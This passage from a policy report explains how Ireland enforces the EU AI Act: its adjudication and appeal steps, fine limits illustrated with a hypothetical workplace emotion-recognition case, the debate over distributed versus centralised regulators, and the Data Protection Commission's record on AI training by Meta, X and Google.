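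4. **The adjudicator makes a finding.** The standard of proof is the balance of probabilities. An adjudicator who finds a breach also determines the fine, after inviting both sides to comment on the amount.
5. **The authority adopts or declines the finding.** It has 14 working days.
6. **The company can appeal to the High Court.** It has 28 working days from the day it receives notice of the authority's decision.
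7. **The High Court confirms the fine.** If the company does not appeal, the authority must apply for confirmation as soon as practicable. The fine has no effect until a judge confirms it.

The fifth step gives the authority only limited power. It can decline a finding of breach only if it is not satisfied that there was a breach. It cannot change the fine, and it must accept a finding of no breach. Only the company can appeal, so the authority cannot challenge a fine it thinks is too low. But the authority decides whether to refer a case, and it can withdraw the case at any time before the adjudicator makes a finding.

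If the company appeals, a High Court judge can annul the decision because of a serious and significant error of law or fact, several smaller errors that together amount to one, or unfair procedures. The judge can then send the case back to an adjudicator or substitute a different decision. A further appeal is possible only on a point of law of exceptional public importance.

If there is no appeal, the court accepts the adjudicator's facts as final. It must confirm the decision unless there is an obvious and fundamental error of law, or the fine is manifestly excessive, in which case the court can reduce it. Irish laws on regulatory fines often require this confirmation because the constitution reserves the administration of justice to the courts. Once confirmed, the fine is enforceable like any other court judgment debt, and the money goes to the state, not the regulator.

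The adjudicators are independent by law, but the government has some power over them. The Minister appoints them from the AI Office of Ireland's nominees and sets the length of their terms, and the government can remove them for reasons such as serious misconduct or a conflict of interest. The authority that brings a case also pays the adjudicator who decides it. The Act reduces the risk of bias by fixing the same daily rate for every adjudicator and every case, so an authority cannot pay more for a favourable decision.

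The three fixed periods for submissions, adoption and appeal add up to 72 working days, or about three and a half months. A full case takes much longer because it also includes the investigation, the adjudicator's decision and the court hearing, for which the Act sets no deadlines.

### Two regulators with their own procedures

Eleven of the thirteen market surveillance authorities come under this procedure, although two of them, Coimisiún na Meán and the Data Protection Commission, cannot use it yet. The Central Bank and the Competition and Consumer Protection Commission have their own procedures. The Act gives no reason, but the Central Bank probably has its own because it already had a system for penalising financial firms under the Central Bank Act 1942. It can now add the EU AI Act's fines to its usual sanctions, normally after an inquiry, and treat a bank's AI breach like the bank's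 other breaches. The notices described above do not apply to the Central Bank because it uses its existing powers instead.

The consumer regulator also works under its own statute, but its procedure for AI fines is new. An officer investigates and writes a report, which cannot recommend a fine. The company has 28 days to comment on the draft and normally another 28 on the final version. At least three members of the regulator's commission, none of whom ordered the investigation, then decide. The company can appeal within 28 days, to the Circuit Court for fines of up to €75,000 and to the High Court above that. If it does not appeal, the Circuit Court confirms the decision, whatever the size of the fine.

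Under this procedure, the consumer regulator cannot impose a fine for breaches of Article 5, which contains the prohibited practices, because the list of breaches it can fine leaves that article out. If a talking toy used banned techniques to manipulate children, the regulator could have it taken off the market but could not fine the maker for the manipulation. The omission looks accidental, because another section of the same procedure sets a maximum fine for prohibited practices.

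### An employer that monitors its workers' emotions

Suppose a delivery company with a worldwide turnover of €2 billion uses software at its call centre in Cork to judge from workers' voices whether they are bored or angry. This is already illegal except for medical or safety reasons, which the company does not have. Ibec's *Update on the EU’s AI Act* (2026) advised Irish employers to check their HR and monitoring tools for this practice.

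Suppose a call centre worker fills in the AI Office of Ireland's complaint form about emotion recognition software used on staff. The Office makes an initial assessment and sends the complaint to the Workplace Relations Commission, the authority for emotion recognition at work. An officer visits the call centre, copies the software's records and serves a prohibition notice with immediate effect. The standard orders in such a notice cover products on sale, so the officer adds a direction to stop using the software on staff. The company has seven working days to appeal.

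The company switches the software off, but it can still be fined for having used it. The officer serves a notice of suspected non-compliance and later refers the case. The file must include the officer's view of how well the company cooperated, which can affect the size of the fine.

The maximum depends on the breach and on who committed it. Article 99 of the EU AI Act sets a fixed sum and a percentage of worldwide annual turnover. The higher of the two applies to a large company and the lower to a small or medium-sized one. For public bodies, Ireland has set its own limit of €1 million:

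| Breach | Limits in the EU AI Act | Company with €2 billion turnover | Firm with €10 million turnover | Irish public body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | €35 million or 7% | €140 million | €700,000 | €1 million |
| Most other duties | €15 million or 3% | €60 million | €300,000 | €1 million |
| Incorrect or misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% | €20 million | €100,000 | €1 million |

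The delivery company could therefore have to pay up to €140 million, though the adjudicator must set a fine that is proportionate as well as dissuasive. The limit for public bodies is much lower, so any private firm with a turnover above about €14.3 million faces a higher maximum for emotion recognition than the country's largest public employer.

If the adjudicator finds a breach and the Workplace Relations Commission adopts the finding, the company must not tell anyone about the notice it receives unless the regulator agrees or publishes the finding. Breaking this rule is a crime with a maximum sentence of five years.

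The case assumes that the Workplace Relations Commission (WRC) can already use these powers, although the regulator is waiting for further legislation. The Act lists the WRC among the authorities that can refer cases for adjudication, and that entry has been in operation since 31 July 2026.

The law that the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment promised for autumn 2026 could settle the question. It could also make the AI Office of Ireland a market surveillance authority, let the consumer regulator fine companies for prohibited practices, and correct the reference in section 102.

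## The arguments for and against spreading enforcement

On 21 May 2024, the Department of Enterprise opened a public consultation on how Ireland should set up its competent authorities. *Public Consultation on National Implementation of EU Harmonised Rules on Artificial Intelligence* lists Ibec, the American Chamber of Commerce Ireland and the trade union congress among the respondents. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, and the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC), the state's human rights watchdog, also responded, and both later criticised the government's plans. At least four regulators that now have AI duties replied too. The Law Society of Ireland, which represents solicitors, told the Department that centralised and distributed models each have advantages and disadvantages.

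The main alternative was a single regulator. In July 2025, four months after the government chose the distributed model, a deputy from Fianna Fáil, one of the governing parties, introduced a bill to create a body closer to a single regulator. The party's *Deputy Naoise Ó Cearúil introduces Bill to establish National Artificial Intelligence Office* (2025) describes a state body that would oversee high-risk systems independently, enforce the rules and help businesses.

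The case for the distributed model depends on four premises:

1. Existing regulators know their own fields better than a new AI agency would.
2. A coordinating office can keep them consistent.
3. They have enough staff and money.
4. They will act independently of a government that wants AI companies to invest in Ireland.

The government could be right about the first and still get weak enforcement if one of the others fails.

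### Knowledge of each field

Ibec, which represents employers, accepts part of the case for spreading enforcement. Its representatives told the Joint Committee on Enterprise, Tourism and Employment on 6 May 2026 that the EU AI Act covers both product safety and fundamental rights, and that existing regulators already have useful knowledge. According to the transcript in VideoParliament's *Albert Dolan* (2026), they were "not against the idea that there could be 13 regulators involved".

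The argument for spreading enforcement is strongest for products. The Health Products Regulatory Authority already knows how a faulty scanner can harm a patient, and AI adds another possible cause. The argument is weaker for many of the uses in Annex III. The Workplace Relations Commission knows employment law, but its inspectors cannot use that knowledge to work out how a model arrived at an applicant's score.

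The Ombudsman for Children's Office (2026), one of the nine fundamental rights bodies, warned in its submission to the committee that a rights body without technical expertise might not recognise the significance of the documents it received from companies. The Office expects these documents to cover system architecture, training data and risk assessments. A labour inspector could have the same trouble with them.

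Dividing the work by sector also makes it easy to overlook groups whose problems cross sectors, such as children. The Ombudsman for Children noted that the General Scheme mentioned children only in the title of the Ombudsman's office. It wanted the state to review why AI companions and chatbots do not count as high-risk for children. It also noted that it can examine complaints only about public bodies, schools and voluntary hospitals, and that Coimisiún na Meán's power to take individual complaints about social media does not cover all AI companies. If a small developer's companion app harms a teenager, it is hard to say which regulator would be responsible.

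A single agency would have the opposite problem. It could hire people who understand AI, but would then have to teach them about lifts, loans and ventilators, or keep asking the regulators who already know. AI expertise is probably easier to share than knowledge of a sector. Shrishak's *Submission to the Irish Government on AI Act Implementation*, the ICCL's response to the 2024 consultation, recommended a group of experts without conflicts of interest that both regulators and rights bodies could draw on. The first premise is therefore convincing for regulated products. For recruitment or public services, whether it is convincing depends on whether the AI Office of Ireland can supply good experts when a regulator needs them.

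### Keeping thirteen regulators consistent

Ibec was less satisfied with how the parts of the model fit together. Its representatives said it was unclear which regulator would take a case, and asked what would happen if two regulators declined it. The planned cooperation forum was for regulators to talk to each other, and Ibec could not see how a company would approach it. Ibec wanted "one door" for companies and the same supervisory powers for every regulator.

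The 2026 Act goes some way towards consistent enforcement. Most of the market surveillance authorities share one set of inspection powers and notices, and the public can send complaints to one office. The adjudicators may do even more for consistency. For most authorities, the same group will rule on cases as different as lifts and job interviews, deciding what counts as a breach and how large the penalty should be.

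However, adjudicators see only the cases that regulators refer to them. The Act still does not adequately resolve Ibec's question about a case that two regulators decline, because the AI Office of Ireland cannot order either of them to take it. The Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence, a separate parliamentary committee, seems to have expected a stronger office. In December 2025 it recommended a coordinated approach across government, led by the national AI Office, which was to be running by August 2026, according to SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report*. The government met that date but gave the office no authority over the regulators.

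Spain chose a more centralised design. Lynch and Davis identify it as the first EU country to set up a dedicated agency for supervising AI, the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA). The agency is a market surveillance authority and the country's single point of contact, and it supports innovation, especially in small companies. AESIA can itself investigate complaints about systems in its remit, whereas the AI Office of Ireland must find another body to investigate the complaints it receives.

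Spain has a single AI agency, AESIA, but its system is more like Ireland's than that suggests. A draft law that the Spanish government approved in March 2025 would leave some fields to other authorities, with the Bank of Spain supervising credit scoring. AESIA also belongs to the ministry for digital transformation, so having one agency does not in itself make supervision independent of the government.

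Spain is ahead on sandboxes. It selected twelve high-risk systems for a trial in April 2025, more than a year before the AI Office of Ireland opened without a sandbox. But Spain approved AESIA's statute in August 2023, almost three years before Ireland passed its Act, and that head start could explain the difference just as well as the enforcement model does.

Neither country appears to have fined anyone under the EU AI Act, so there are no enforcement results to compare. Even a few fines would be weak evidence, because the high-risk rules, where most of the coordination problems will arise, do not apply yet.

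### Staff and money

A new agency would have to hire inspectors, lawyers and managers before it could open its first case. Ireland's existing authorities have these staff, and the delay to the high-risk rules gives them time to prepare. But the new law does not give inspectors who are busy with factories or toys any more time to work on AI.

Article 70(3) of the EU AI Act requires each competent authority to have "a sufficient number of personnel permanently available" with an in-depth understanding of AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and safety risks. Lynch and Davis suggest that Ireland may intend to meet this requirement through the AI Office of Ireland's experts. This would be a generous reading of the article, because experts shared among thirteen regulators are not permanently available to any one of them.

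Several critics raised concerns about resources before the Bill passed. The watchdog IHREC warned of an "inadequately resourced" system in *Commission raises concerns over independence, coherence and transparency in proposed AI legislation* (2026), issued for the hearing on 13 May. Rose Conway-Walsh of Sinn Féin, the main opposition party, welcomed the Bill in the Dáil but wanted resources and independent oversight to go with it, according to the summary in VideoParliament's *Rose Conway-Walsh*.

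The Ombudsman for Children was the most specific, saying it would need lawyers to draft requests for documents, staff who could follow technical tests and people to deal with regulators in every sector that affects children. The General Scheme offered the rights bodies no extra money, no place in the cooperation forum and no access to the AI Office of Ireland's experts. The final Act still provides those experts only to competent authorities. Coimisiún na Meán and the Data Protection Commission qualify because they are also competent authorities, but the other seven rights bodies do not.

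The ICCL also worried that helping companies in sandboxes would take staff away from enforcement, so Shrishak wanted regulators to run sandboxes with separate staff. Ireland has partly avoided this problem by giving the sandbox to the AI Office of Ireland, which has no inspectors to divert, but regulators will still have to spend some time on companies' tests.

The government offered few figures to answer these doubts. A week before the Dáil finished with the Bill, Lynch and Davis could find no public regulatory impact analysis, the document in which a department normally sets out a law's costs. The Department had published a test of the EU AI Act's effects on small and medium-sized firms, but it did not address what regulators need. The third premise therefore has the least public evidence behind it. Some may come from the report on authorities' resources that each country must send the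 Commission every two years. The next is due by August 2027, four months before the high-risk rules for recruitment and the other Annex III uses begin.

### Independence from the government

In October 2025, the AI Office of Ireland was still planned as part of the Department. RTÉ's *Call for national AI office to be independent of government* reported that the ICCL wanted an independent body similar to the Data Protection Commission, with its own budget, a commissioner and enough technical experts. The General Scheme of February 2026 partly met these demands by making the office a separate statutory body, and the ICCL welcomed its publication, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI Office will be statutory independent body*. However, the scheme did not guarantee the office a budget.

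IHREC still objected that ministers would control the office. It argued that this was inconsistent with the EU AI Act, which requires competent authorities to work independently and without bias. The legal argument was stronger in May, when the government still planned to make the office a market surveillance authority and therefore a competent authority. The government has since dropped that plan, but the Minister can still direct some of the office's work and decides its funding.

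IHREC's argument applies better to the Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, who is a competent authority and can hardly be independent of the government. The Health Service Executive has a different conflict of interest, because it runs many of the services whose AI it would supervise under the February plan. IHREC also wanted a compulsory national register of the AI that public bodies use, which would have made it easier for outsiders to monitor the state's use of AI. The register in the 2026 Act is much narrower.

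Paul Murphy, a left-wing deputy, made a broader criticism in the Dáil debate on amendments, arguing that putting the office under the Department of Enterprise showed that the government saw AI overwhelmingly as an enterprise issue (transcript in VideoParliament's *Paul Murphy*). Murphy also thinks that AI currently does more harm than good, but the tension in the office's tasks doesn't depend on that view. The office has to coordinate enforcement and also "drive AI innovation and adoption across Ireland", in the government's words, quoted in The Irish Times' *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body*. Its board includes an official from the Department and a director of Enterprise Ireland.

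The government can reply that the regulators, rather than the office, investigate and impose fines, and that spreading this work among them makes political pressure harder to apply. The Health and Safety Authority, the consumer regulator and the Workplace Relations Commission come under the Department of Enterprise, but the Central Bank, the Data Protection Commission and the Health Products Regulatory Authority do not. A minister who wanted to spare AI companies from enforcement would have to influence several bodies with separate legal mandates, whereas Spain has one main agency. This is a good argument for the distributed model, but the model protects less against neglect than against interference, because a government could still reduce enforcement by not funding it.

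### Ireland as a base for AI companies

Google, Meta, Microsoft, X and TikTok run large parts of their European business from Dublin, and OpenAI and Anthropic also serve European users through Irish companies. IDA Ireland, the state agency that works to attract and keep foreign investment, treats AI as a source of growth in its strategy for 2025 to 2029. The agency comes under the Department of Enterprise, so the minister responsible for attracting these companies is also responsible for the law that regulates them.

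Ireland's enforcement of the EU AI Act affects people elsewhere in the EU, but less than its enforcement of data protection law does. Under the GDPR, a company active in several countries deals mainly with the regulator where it has its main EU establishment, so complaints about Meta or Google from all over the EU end up in Dublin. The AI Act has no such arrangement for national authorities. A French regulator can act against a system on sale in France even if the provider is Irish, and the European Commission supervises the largest developers' own models. If Ireland enforced the Act leniently, other countries would therefore have more ways to respond than they have under the GDPR.

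However, strict enforcement in Ireland can spread to other EU countries. If an Irish authority restricts an AI system that presents a risk, and the system's effects reach beyond Ireland, the authority must tell the Commission and the other member states. If nobody objects within three months, or 30 days for a prohibited practice, those states must restrict the system too. Irish regulators can also help foreign regulators investigate the same system, because companies have staff and records in Dublin.

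Ireland also has temporary influence through the Presidency of the Council of the EU, which it holds from 1 July to 31 December 2026. In the Council, national governments negotiate and adopt EU laws with the European Parliament. Irish ministers and officials chair most of the Council's meetings and look for compromises, although Ireland gets no extra vote. Burke linked the Bill to the Presidency, presenting it in Anglo Celt's *Government announce Artificial Intelligence Bill* as a signal of Ireland's commitment to responsible AI. IHREC's chief commissioner, Liam Herrick, had said in May that leadership during the Presidency had to rest on public trust and effective regulation.

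Ireland's Council Presidency came too late to shape the main deal on the EU AI Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which negotiators agreed on 7 May and the Parliament approved on 16 June. A companion proposal on data, cybersecurity and privacy could matter more to Dublin's technology companies. The Commission's draft would state that developers can rely on their "legitimate interests" to train AI on personal data, which is the issue behind several of the cases below. Ireland chairs any Council talks on the proposal held before the end of 2026.

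### The Data Protection Commission's record on AI

The Data Protection Commission's dealings with three large AI companies over their training data are the best evidence of how an Irish regulator treats such companies.

In 2024 Meta planned to train its AI on adults' public posts on Facebook and Instagram, but it paused the plan that June after talks with the regulator. In April 2025 it announced that it would go ahead, and it started on 27 May. By then the regulator had obtained clearer notices, a simpler objection form and more time for users to submit it, among other changes. It also asked Meta to report on how well the safeguards worked. A court in Cologne refused a German consumer group's urgent request to stop the training. The regulator delayed Meta by about eleven months and improved the terms without a fine or a formal finding.

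In August 2024, after X had started using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the Data Protection Commission applied to the High Court for an urgent order, the first time it had used this power. X agreed on 8 August to suspend its use of posts collected between 7 May and 1 August. The case ended on 4 September, when X made the commitment permanent. In April 2025 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether X had lawfully used public posts to train Grok. It appears to be still open, and is separate from the 2026 inquiry into sexualised images.

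An inquiry began in September 2024 into whether Google should have carried out a data protection impact assessment, a formal study of the risks to people, before it used Europeans' data to develop its language model PaLM 2. Google had already moved its chatbot to the newer Gemini models when the inquiry began. There is still no known decision.

In the same month, the Data Protection Commission asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, for an opinion on AI models. The Board adopted Opinion 28/2024 on 17 December. It concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that regulators must judge anonymity case by case. Developers may be able to rely on legitimate interests if they need the data and people's rights do not outweigh those interests. Training a model unlawfully can also affect whether its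 later use is lawful. The request gave every authority in the EU a common position, though it can look like hesitation by a regulator that already had the leading role. Meta cited the opinion when it resumed training.

The Data Protection Commission has acted quickly against big technology companies, which counts against the idea that Irish regulators leave them alone. It took X to court within months and got Meta to stop before training began. It has been much slower to decide whether anyone broke the law, and it appears to have imposed no fines over AI training. It prefers to negotiate changes, which may suit a technology that changes faster than an inquiry can be completed, but leaves other companies with few precedents.

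The Data Protection Commission has imposed very large fines in other fields, including €1.2 billion on Meta in 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States. It had not thought a fine necessary in that case, but the European Data Protection Board instructed it to impose one. No equivalent body can order an Irish regulator to fine a company under the EU AI Act.

Data protection cases are therefore a limited guide to enforcement of the AI rules. They are most useful for predicting how the Data Protection Commission will handle its own share of the work, such as AI in policing or border control, where it may again seek changes first and penalties later. Even there, it will often deal with public bodies instead of multinationals, and an adjudicator will decide on any fine. The European Commission will handle most disputes with Meta, Google and X over their own models. The Data Protection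 Commission's habits are a poor guide to how the National Transport Authority and the Workplace Relations Commission will act, because neither has a comparable history with large AI developers.
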